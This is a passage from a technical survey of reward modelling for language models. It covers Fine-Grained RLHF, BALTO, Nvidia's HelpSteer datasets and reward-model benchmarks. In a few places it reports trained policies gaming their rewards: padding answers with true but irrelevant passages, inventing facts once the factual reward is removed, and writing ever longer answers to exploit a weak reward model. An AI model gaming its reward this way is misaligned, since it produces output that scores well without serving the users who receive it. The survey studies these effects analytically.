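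Unlike ordinary RLHF, the method rewards the policy throughout an answer instead of only at the end, and it uses several reward models that each check for one kind of fault. Wu and colleagues tested the change in timing alone on a detoxification task, which aimed to stop a model from writing offensive text. They tested both changes together on long answers to factual questions.

### What the raters marked

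The questions came from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions with more than one reasonable answer. One example is when the French joined the American Revolution on the colonists' side. France began secretly shipping supplies in 1775 but signed a treaty of alliance only in 1778, so a good answer has to explain both. Each question came with Wikipedia passages, so raters could check an answer without doing their own research.

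Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a Google language model with under a billion parameters, on 1,000 human-written answers. The model then answered the other 2,853 training questions, and crowdworkers marked the errors in one answer per question. The researchers had chosen 15 workers from about 70 entries to a qualification test.

| Kind of error | Unit that gets a reward | Agreement between two raters | Reward model's output |
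|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Sub-sentence, ending at a comma, semicolon or full stop | 83% | +1 or −1 |
| False or not supported by the passages | Sentence | 92% | +1 or −1 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | A score with no fixed range |

The agreement figures come from 300 answers that two people marked independently. They rarely marked exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore attached rewards to sentences and sub-sentences instead of to the marked words. Chance alone could account for much of the 85% agreement on missing information. Raters found 75% of answers incomplete, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about 63% of the time.

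The relevance and factual models were trained directly on the raters' marks. The completeness model was trained on pairs of answers, using the same loss as an ordinary reward model, but a program built the pairs without any rater comparing them. Raters had also rewritten each answer to correct its errors. The program identified the passage sentences that the corrected answer drew on, did the same for four new answers from the language model, and paired the new answers according to how well their sentences matched those of the corrected answer.

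### The reward for one answer

The formula for the combined reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_{\phi_k}(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

There are $K$ reward models, and model $k$ divides the answer into $L_k$ segments. $R_{\phi_k}(x,y,j)$ is its score for segment $j$, and $w_k$ is the weight the developer gives that model. $T_j^k$ is the position of the segment's last token. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so each score applies only at the end of its segment. The last term is the KL penalty, applied token by token.

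Suppose that someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is, when it was finished and how tall it is. The model replies that the tower stands in Paris, beside the Seine; that workers finished it in 1899; and that it is 330 meters tall, and its paint is brown. If each of these points is a sentence, the reply has three sentences and five sub-sentences. Assume that the reward models notice the wrong date and the irrelevant remark about paint, and that the completeness model gives the reply 0.2. With the weights that Wu and colleagues used (0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness) and without the KL penalty, the rewards are:

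| Reward arrives after | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tower stands in Paris, | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| beside the Seine. | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 |
| Workers finished it in 1899. | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| It is 330 meters tall, | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| and its paint is brown. | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.06 | +0.26 |

The total is 1.46. If the date were right, the third row would be +0.8 and the total would be 2.46, with the other rows unchanged. An ordinary reward model might instead give the whole reply a single reward of 0.4, at the last token.

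The timing matters because PPO scores each token using the rewards that come after it. A single reward at the end applies to both the wrong date and the correct height. When there is a reward after each segment, the penalty for the date comes before the model writes about the height, so it doesn't count against the height. The penalty can still count against the first sentence, but PPO gives less weight to later rewards. At the setting Wu and colleagues chose, a reward 20 tokens later counts for at most 36% ($0.95^{20}$) of an immediate one.

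### The same reward, delivered earlier

In the detoxification test, GPT-2 large continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentences from the web that tend to provoke offensive text. The rewards came from Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector already trained on millions of human annotations, so the test needed no new labels.

Perspective scores text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). In the holistic version, the reward was 1 minus the score of the finished text. In the sentence-level version, each sentence's reward was the amount by which it lowered the score. Suppose the score starts at 0 and is 0.05, 0.60 and 0.55 after three sentences. The sentence rewards are then −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05. These add up to −0.55, while the holistic reward is 0.45. The sum and the holistic reward always differ by the same constant because the intermediate scores cancel out, so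 both versions rank finished texts the same way and differ only in when they give the reward.

Sentence-level rewards worked much better than the holistic reward. Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations of each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. These scores averaged 0.192 for the original GPT-2, 0.130 after training with the holistic reward and 0.081 after training with sentence-level rewards. Toxicity also fell in fewer training steps with sentence-level rewards. Perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a larger language model, was 9.77 with sentence-level rewards and 11.75 with the holistic reward, compared with 9.58 for the original model.

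However, Perspective supplied both the training reward and the test score, so the policies could have learned to exploit its errors. After tuning each version separately, the researchers also used different KL penalty weights, 0.3 with the holistic reward and 0.1 with sentence rewards. The sentence-reward policy was therefore penalized less for moving away from GPT-2, which may explain part of its lead, although its text was also more fluent as measured by perplexity.

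### Results on long answers

For the question-answering test, Wu and colleagues also collected ordinary preferences from the same workers and trained a competing model on them. The table shows the reward models' scores for the answers to 948 test questions.

| Training | Sub-sentences predicted relevant | Sentences predicted factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 written answers | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
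| Fine-tuning on all 3,853 written answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 |
| 1,000 answers, then preference RLHF | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| 1,000 answers, then Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

The predicted rate of factual errors fell from 25.1% of sentences to 18.4% with Fine-Grained RLHF and to 21.9% with preference RLHF. These scores favor Fine-Grained RLHF because they come from the reward models used to train it. But human raters who assessed answers to 200 of the questions also found fewer factual errors in its answers than in those of the other three models, and fewer relevance errors than in those from preference RLHF. They judged its answers more complete than those from preference RLHF in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and equally complete in the rest.

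Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to judgments that are easier to learn from. Their completeness model picked the better answer in 70.9% of pairs it had not seen, compared with 57.2% for the model trained on overall preferences. Guessing would give 50%. But the two figures come from different kinds of pairs. A program created the completeness labels by a fixed rule, which should be easier to learn than the choices of people weighing several faults at once.

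The factual model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly and the relevance model 69.6% of sub-sentences. About 68% of the sentences used to train the factual model contained no factual errors, so a model that labelled every sentence error-free would have scored about 68% on similar data. The relevance model had almost equal numbers of good and bad examples, so its score is further above the level of guessing. Most of its mistakes involved background information, where it is unclear how much a reader wants.

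### Changing the weights

With separate reward models, a developer can set the trade-off between qualities openly, instead of leaving it to the mix of comparisons as Anthropic did. Wu and colleagues changed it by varying the relevance weight alone:

- **Relevance weight 0.4:** answers became 24% shorter than at the default of 0.3, and the share of sub-sentences predicted relevant rose from 51% to 64%. The share of sentences predicted factual fell from 82% to 76%, and answers became less complete.
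- **Relevance weight 0.2:** answers became 11% longer and more complete. The factual share rose to 86%, but the relevant share fell to 43%.

The reward formula helps explain the changes in length. At the default weights, a true but irrelevant sentence with no commas earns 0.5 for being true and loses 0.3 for being irrelevant, for a net gain of 0.2. The gain is 0.1 at the higher relevance weight and 0.3 at the lower one. A policy can therefore raise its reward by copying true statements from the passages, even when they are irrelevant.

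Removing one reward model at a time made the conflict plainer. These results are for the 500 development questions:

| Reward models used | Predicted relevant | Predicted factual | Completeness score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | |
| No relevance model | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 76% longer |
| No factual model | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 23% shorter |
| No completeness model | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 8% shorter |

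The policy copied long stretches of the passages when it was trained without the relevance model. Without the factual model, it answered directly, ignored the passages and often made things up. The reward weights are a practical control, but someone has to choose them. Wu and colleagues searched for a combination that let all three rewards rise during training, which doesn't establish that readers wanted that balance.

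### The price of a marked error

Wu and colleagues say that fine-grained feedback costs no more than preferences, since each task took about six minutes per question and paid \$1.65 on average. The two tasks covered different amounts of text:

| Task | Time | Pay | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the errors in one answer and correct it | About 6 minutes | \$1.65 | Located errors and a corrected answer |
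| Compare four answers | About 6 minutes | \$1.65 | Six pairwise preferences |
| Write an answer | About 15 minutes | \$4.13 at the same hourly rate | One example to imitate |

Error marking took the same time per question but four times as long per answer. Raters spent some of the six minutes on the correction, which provided the completeness labels but which other projects might not need. In both tasks, raters also saw a human-written reference answer from ASQA. Wu and colleagues say that the reference isn't needed in practice, but they don't report how fast or consistent raters would be without it.

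The comparison between the trained models is still fair on cost, because each method used the same questions and the same pay per question. Marking errors in 2,853 answers at these rates takes about 285 hours and costs \$4,700. Having people write those answers instead would take about 713 hours and cost \$11,800. The model that imitated the full set of written answers scored lower on all three measures. Neither figure includes defining error categories and checking the raters, which must be repeated for each new kind of task.

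A later timing study gives a closer comparison because raters looked at the same amount of text in both conditions. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people compared two long answers, and some also highlighted what they liked and disliked and ticked reasons. Those who did took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for the comparison alone, presumably because raters spend most of the time reading. They only had to mark what stood out to them, while raters working for Wu and colleagues had to look for every error.

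### How strong the result is

Better scores for facts and completeness do not guarantee that people will prefer an answer overall. When raters compared the two trained models' whole answers to the 200 questions, they preferred those from Fine-Grained RLHF in 30.5% of cases and those from preference RLHF in 24.5%, and rated the remaining 45% as ties.

A sign test drops the ties and asks how often a fair coin would give such an uneven split. In 110 tosses the expected number of heads is 55, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{110}/2 \approx 5.24$. With the usual half-point correction,

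$$z = \frac{61 - 55 - 0.5}{5.24} \approx 1.05,$$

which corresponds to a two-sided probability of about 0.29. If neither model were better overall, a gap at least this large would still appear in more than a quarter of such tests. The same proportions would have reached the usual 5% threshold with roughly 600 questions.

The result for completeness is firmer. The percentages correspond to 39 wins and 19 losses against preference RLHF, a split with a probability of about 0.01 under the same test. Against the model that imitated all the written answers, the count was 44 to 34, with a probability of about 0.31. The evidence therefore supports a gain on a quality that the method targeted, but not a clear gain in overall preference. Matching preference RLHF on overall preference is still a respectable result, because preference RLHF was trained on that measure directly.

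The competing reward model may also have been weak. It was right 57.2% of the time, which gives a policy little guidance, while InstructGPT's reward models reached 69.6% even with raters whose labels they had not been trained on. The same small group of workers supplied the training labels and judged the results, so their shared habits could have influenced both. The policies, GPT-2 and T5, were old and small even by 2023 standards, and for the long answers they were always given the relevant passages.

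### Rewards for single tokens

Later experiments used larger models and smaller units of text. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied hallucinations, which are statements that the supplied documents contradict or do not support. When Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answered financial questions, hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of an average answer. But when it answered the same question eight times, at least one answer contained a hallucination in 94.7% of cases. Penalizing a whole answer for a hallucination therefore mostly penalizes correct text.

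In BALTO, another language model extracts factual claims, checks them against the documents and narrows each false claim down to the tokens that make it false. Each of those tokens gets −1, and each token in a supported claim gets $N^-/N^+$, where $N^-$ is the number of false tokens and $N^+$ the number of supported ones. If the year 1899 took up one token in the Eiffel Tower reply and ten tokens belonged to supported claims, the year would get −1 and each of the ten would get +0.1. The rewards add up to zero, and an answer with no errors gets no reward, which removes the incentive to pad it with safe statements.

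Li and colleagues compared this with giving every supported token a fixed +1, which resembles the fixed bonus for each correct sentence in Fine-Grained RLHF. On the financial questions, the fixed reward lowered the share of hallucination-free answers from 92.5% to 49.6% but raised the informativeness score from 57.9 to 77.4. Removing the positive reward made answers both less informative and less accurate. Penalizing the whole false claim instead of the wrong tokens lowered the hallucination-free share to 82.4%.

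Whole-answer rewards remained competitive. With GRPO, an alternative to PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, a reward for the proportion of correct claims made 91.7% of the financial answers hallucination-free, 0.8 points below BALTO. BALTO's lead was larger on RAGTruth, a collection of document-based tasks, at 98.4% against 92.0%. On both datasets, however, BALTO made the smaller Qwen3-4B's answers so much less informative that its overall score, which Li and colleagues calculated by multiplying the hallucination-free share by informativeness, fell below its level before training. Informativeness is measured against the untrained model's own answers, which favors that model.

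Other methods give rewards to parts of an answer without anyone marking errors. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides an answer's single score among its sentences and tokens, so that the shares add up to the original score. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) describes a model that learns sentence scores from whole-answer preferences, and reports a 2.7% average improvement over a response-level model on RewardBench, a test of reward models. These methods need no extra labelling, but they have to infer which sentence mattered. If raters overlooked the wrong date when they compared two answers, dividing up their judgment won't reveal it.

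Dense rewards can also require extra computation. The three reward models for long answers added only about 1% to training time. In mathematics, however, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that training with a reward that scored steps by sampling continuations did 14.3 points worse than training with a final-answer reward when both used the same number of generated tokens.

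### Whether models can mark the errors

Wu and colleagues left open whether a model such as GPT-4 could replace their raters. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues paid crowdworkers about \$500 to mark errors in 1,000 short texts such as weather reports, while OpenAI's o3-mini did the same job for \$3.60. When the researchers checked samples of the marks without knowing their source, they judged 49.5% of the models' marks fully correct across two tasks, and 45% of the crowdworkers' marks on the one task where they checked both.

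Both people and models still have difficulty marking exactly where an error is. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured how often two annotators marked overlapping errors in a translation, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Two people scored 0.51, and a person and a model scored between 0.39 and 0.44. For minor errors, two people scored 0.33, and a person and a model scored at most 0.17. The researchers judged both people and models unreliable in most of the settings they tested.

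Models do better when they can check a claim against a document. When people checked 90 answers, they found that the evaluator in BALTO caught 92.4% of the hallucinated claims, and that 81.3% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated. False alarms can do more harm than missed errors. When Li and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels, marking 20% of the supported tokens as false cut the overall score by 38%, while missing 20% of the false tokens cut it by 9%.

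Imperfect labels can still improve a policy. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write criticism and mark good and bad spans, then trained a smaller reward model to do the same. The smaller model found 71% of the tokens GPT-4o had marked as bad in code, 43% in summaries and 22% in general question answering. PPO still did better with this model's rewards than with one score per answer on all three tasks.

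Checking facts without supplied documents is slower. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that an automatic checker that searches the web can take several minutes to check one answer, and that a policy can raise its factuality score by writing true but less relevant statements. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) cut the cost with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and using the probes cost about 90 times less than calling Gemini each time. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained policy making fewer errors in the first place. The rest came from corrections the probes triggered while the system was running.

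Most of this work concerns facts, where raters can settle a disagreement by checking a source. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, raters could also mark a passage as one-sided, wrong in tone or something they disagreed with, and their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that a rater who leaves a sentence unmarked may still share someone else's objection to it. A simple sentence-level reward model would treat every unmarked sentence as approved, so it could learn the wrong preferences.

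They used the marks differently, having the model rewrite each disliked passage in turn and training it to prefer each new version to the one before. In a test on 40 prompts, human judges rated the resulting model 169 Elo points above one trained on ordinary comparisons, which implies that it would win about 73% of direct contests. The 95% interval for the gap is wide, from 4 to 247 points, and the rewriting itself may account for much of the gain.

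## HelpSteer and the scoring of separate qualities

Raters can also record what is wrong with an answer without marking where. The chipmaker Nvidia, which also trains language models, had people score whole answers on several qualities and released the results as open datasets that companies may use commercially. It published HelpSteer in 2023, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference in 2024, and HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025. Zhilin Wang was the first author of all four papers. By 2025, Nvidia had gone back from scoring separate qualities to comparing whole answers.

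### Five scores for each answer

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, argued that comparisons don't specify what makes one answer more helpful than another, so a model trained on them may simply learn to prefer longer answers. They had raters score each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities:

| Quality | What raters scored | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
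|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the answer is overall | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | Whether it has all the relevant facts and no errors | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | Whether it is consistent and clear | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | Whether writing it would take expertise | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | How much detail it gives | 0.26 | 0.06 |

A 4 for helpfulness means that the answer is perfectly helpful, but a 4 for verbosity only means that it is very detailed. The Eiffel Tower answer with the wrong year might get 2 for helpfulness, 2 for correctness and 4 for coherence. Those scores show that the answer has a factual problem, but not which sentence it is in.

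About 200 raters in the United States, hired through Scale AI, rated 37,120 answers. They took an English test and a training course that ended with scoring 35 sample answers. One person rated each answer, and at least two others reviewed the rating. Wang and colleagues preferred ratings to comparisons between pairs partly because the work of rating grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the number of possible pairs grows much faster. Ranking the answers, as InstructGPT's raters did, also avoids much of the work of comparing every pair.

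Nvidia first used the ratings without reinforcement learning, in a method called SteerLM. A model trained on the ratings predicts scores for a large set of existing conversations. The language model then learns to imitate those conversations with the scores in its input, so developers can later ask for an answer with high scores. A version of Llama 2 70B trained this way scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions graded by GPT-4. That was the best result at the time for an open model that had not learned from a more powerful one.

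### Fewer answers, more raters

The first HelpSteer had only one rating per answer, so Nvidia couldn't measure how much raters agreed. For the next dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), it engaged about 1,000 US raters to score 21,362 answers, two for each of 10,681 prompts. Three people scored each answer, and two more scored it if the first three's helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Answers had 3.41 raters on average, which implies that about a fifth of them needed the extra two. Each rater scored both answers to a prompt in succession, which helped keep the scores consistent. As before, at least two people reviewed every annotation.

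The papers describe the labour in detail but give no pay rate or total cost. Nvidia and Scale AI kept three ratings for each answer, about 64,000 in total, and discarded about half of all the annotations, so raters must have produced about 128,000. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human judgment, these would have cost roughly \$128,000 or more.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

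$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of answers to which one rater gave score $i$ and another gave score $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if their scores were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Because the formula squares the differences, a disagreement of four points counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one point.

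| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After better guidelines and checks | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The first rise came after Nvidia clarified its guidelines for difficult cases, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest ratings when an answer had five, all of which contributed to it. The second came from dropping the samples, about 10% of the total, whose remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points.

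Some of this improvement would occur even if nobody rated more carefully. If five raters each chose between two scores by tossing a coin, at least three would always match. Keeping the three closest ratings would then give a kappa of 1, although the scores would contain no information about the answers. The effect must be much weaker in HelpSteer2, since most answers had only three raters, but the final 0.791 still overstates how well people agree on helpfulness.

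The resulting data was still useful. *RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. A Llama 3 70B reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. The same base model scored 66.1% when trained on HelpSteer and 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's comparisons. HelpSteer2 also had newer prompts and answers from stronger models, so more careful rating may account for only part of the gain.

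### What the filter removes

If five raters score an answer 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0, the average is 2.4. The filter keeps only the three closest ratings, which raises the average to 3.7 and hides the disagreement. This is an improvement if the two low scores came from careless raters, but it loses useful information if those raters noticed a false claim or wanted a shorter answer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of about 12,000 pairs, and in 15% of all pairs raters on both sides had strong preferences. In a sample of the disagreements, 44% involved the amount of detail, 32% the format and 22% an unclear prompt, with some pairs in more than one category. Errors in the answers played a part in 24%, so most of the disagreement was about what people wanted, which more careful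 checking would not resolve.

The lost information affects the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict helpfulness scores from majority labels. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie, so it treated strong disagreement almost like agreement on a winner. Training on every rater's scores separately did not solve the problem. Predicting a distribution of scores for each answer identified the divisive pairs better. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach with a reward model that can represent several separate clusters of opinion about the same answer.

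### Predicting scores instead of choices

HelpSteer2's reward model is a language model with a final layer that returns five numbers, one for each quality. It learns by regression, which means that training reduces the squared difference between predicted and actual scores:

$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{5N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(r_{\phi,k}(x_i,y_i) - s_{i,k}\big)^2.$$

Here $s_{i,k}$ is the average human score for quality $k$ of answer $i$, $r_{\phi,k}$ is the model's prediction and $N$ is the number of answers. If an answer's average helpfulness score is 3, predicting 2 adds 1 to the sum and predicting 1 adds 4.

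A Bradley-Terry model learns only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so an answer with a reward of 4 on one prompt may be worse than an answer with a reward of 2 on another. A regression model learns to predict the raters' scores, so its rewards are comparable across prompts if raters use the scale consistently.

This matters most when developers use a reward model to select training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings and used them to select the top 30% of answers across 1,123 prompts. Some models learned only how answers to the same prompt differed, while others also learned each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models that also learned the average selected answers that people had rated 0.12 points higher, but they were slightly worse at ranking answers to the same prompt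 (75.3% against 76.1%). With HelpSteer2 data, regression beat Bradley-Terry training by 0.18 points. In a preliminary experiment, however, a language model trained on better-selected data showed no improvement.

For reinforcement learning the difference matters less. If every answer to a prompt gains the same amount of reward, the policy that maximizes the usual objective stays the same. What PPO does need is a single number, so Nvidia combined three of the five scores:

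$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}.$$

The Eiffel Tower answer with scores of 2, 2 and 4 would get 4.7, while an answer with 4 for all three would get 7.6. The weights make the trade-off explicit. Wang and colleagues, not the raters, chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench.

The policies improved only a little. PPO raised the MT Bench score of a fine-tuned Llama 3 70B from 7.96 to 8.13, and a new version of SteerLM raised it to 8.28. PPO also lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 60% to 56%.

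### Ratings and comparisons on the same answers

Researchers had trained both kinds of reward model before, but on different data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) made a direct comparison possible in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by releasing the preferences that raters had given alongside their scores for the HelpSteer2 answers. The preference scale ran from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, so raters had to prefer one answer unless neither was valid. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained.

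Raters' preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Comparisons can therefore capture differences too small for a five-point scale.

All the reward models in the test started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4% |
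| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0% |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness regression, then ordinary Bradley-Terry | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

Scaled Bradley-Terry multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. At a reward gap of 1, a "slightly better" pair adds 0.31 to the loss and a "much better" pair adds 0.94, as if it appeared three times in the dataset.

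The test has 2,985 items, so a score near 93% has a standard error of about half a point. The gap between the best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch is smaller than that. Wang and colleagues concluded that the form of the data matters less than using all the information in it, including the strength of each preference.

They attribute the success of the combination to ratings and comparisons containing different information. Regression also gives Bradley-Terry training a better starting point. However, ordinary Bradley-Terry training after regression made the helpfulness model slightly worse, and only the scaled version improved it. Moving the model's parameters further in the direction that scaled training had moved them raised the result to 94.1%, after a search through almost 30 settings.

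Here the model trained on helpfulness alone was at least as accurate as the one trained on all five qualities. This is less surprising given that correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2, which means they shared 89% of their variance. The other scores still let a developer see why an answer did badly or ask for a less wordy one.

### Specialists and more languages

HelpSteer2 left out programming and every language except English because its raters weren't qualified to judge them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, filled these gaps with 40,476 pairs of answers:

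| Subset | Pairs | Extra requirement for raters |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | A degree in a relevant subject |
| Programming, in 14 languages | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering |
| Conversations in 13 languages other than English | 8,063 | Fluency in the language |

More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five of them compared each pair on the scale from −3 to 3 and explained their choice in one or two sentences. They could search the web but not use language models. Nvidia did not collect the five separate scores for this dataset. It again kept the three closest judgments and dropped pairs with large disagreements. The remaining judgments had a kappa of 0.89.

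The written explanations have become the most detailed part of the data. They did not help in HelpSteer2-Preference, where a model trained to explain its choice before making it scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for one trained only to name the better answer. A later paper, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), describes turning the HelpSteer3 explanations into checklists and rewarding a model when its reasons match them, which worked better than rewarding correct choices alone. *RLBFF* (2025) describes converting written feedback on the HelpSteer3 answers into yes-or-no judgments on named principles.

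These methods train generative reward models, which write a critique before they judge. Generative models trained on HelpSteer3 data were more accurate than Bradley-Terry models but needed over 100 times as much computing for each judgment. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computing needed by having a model give an immediate verdict and write a critique only when its confidence was low. On RM-Bench, a newer test of reward models, this approach was 81.9% accurate, compared with 74.8% without critiques and 84.2% with a critique every time.

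### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

Nvidia's reward models led the RewardBench ranking twice, with 92.0% in June 2024 and 94.1% that October. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest because the best models soon passed 95% and the test contained clues unrelated to quality. In its mathematics questions, for example, correct and incorrect solutions gave the final answer in different formats. GPT-4 had also supplied some of the labels, which favored reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments.

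RM-Bench removes many of these clues by pairing a correct answer with a version that contains a small error, sometimes a single changed word, and by varying length and formatting. The HelpSteer2 model that had scored 92.0% on RewardBench scored only 69.5% on RM-Bench, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). In the same comparison, a model with 8 billion parameters from Skywork's second series, trained on 40 million preference pairs, scored 96.0%, so RM-Bench also leaves little room for higher scores.

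*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the original test. A reward model usually has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The 1,865 prompts cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Most come from real conversations that earlier tests had not used. The best model in the paper, another from Skywork's second series, scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

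### Whether the scores predict a better policy

A reward model's score on such a test is a good guide to how well it picks from finished answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The quality of the chosen answers correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87.

The scores predict the results of reinforcement learning much less well. When the same researchers used 17 reward models for PPO, those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models produced poor policies because they had started from a different model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a leading reward model to their own model instead of using the leading one directly.

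HelpSteer3-Preference contains an even clearer mismatch. Nvidia trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against three reward models and tested the resulting models on Arena Hard, where a language model judges responses to 500 difficult user prompts. Before this training, the model scored 62.4.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy's Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English subsets | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
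| HelpSteer3, multilingual subset | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the weakest policy. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the best reward model scored highest, but the other two were ranked in the wrong order. Answer length may partly explain the mismatch between RM-Bench scores and policy performance. The English reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench fell by 24.8 points when the wrong answer was longer than the right one, while the multilingual model's fell by 6.4. RM-Bench penalizes reward models that prefer longer answers, but the language model that judges Arena Hard may prefer them too.

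Other researchers have also found only a weak link between a reward model's benchmark score and the results of training with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) concludes from experiments with reward models of several sizes that vulnerability to exploitation matters more than the benchmark score. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model led the policy to write longer and longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length stable.

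One remedy is to check why a reward model prefers an answer. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy on HelpSteer3 comparisons correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policy, while a score that also included the reward model's reasons correlated at 0.95. However, the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation hard to find. Another remedy is to weight mistakes by the harm they do in training, since some wrong rankings are harmless or even useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that this usually improves predictions of the trained policy's performance, although the correlation can remain weak.

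## Sparrow, PRISM and ratings of rules and values

Nvidia's five scores describe how good an answer is, but not whether it broke a particular rule. A year before HelpSteer, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow on people's judgments of whether it had broken any of 23 written rules.

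### One rule at a time

Sparrow started from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, and could search the web with Google. Its training used two kinds of human judgment. In one task, participants saw several answers to the same question and picked the one they liked most. Only some answers came with evidence from a search, so the preference model also learned when an answer needed evidence.

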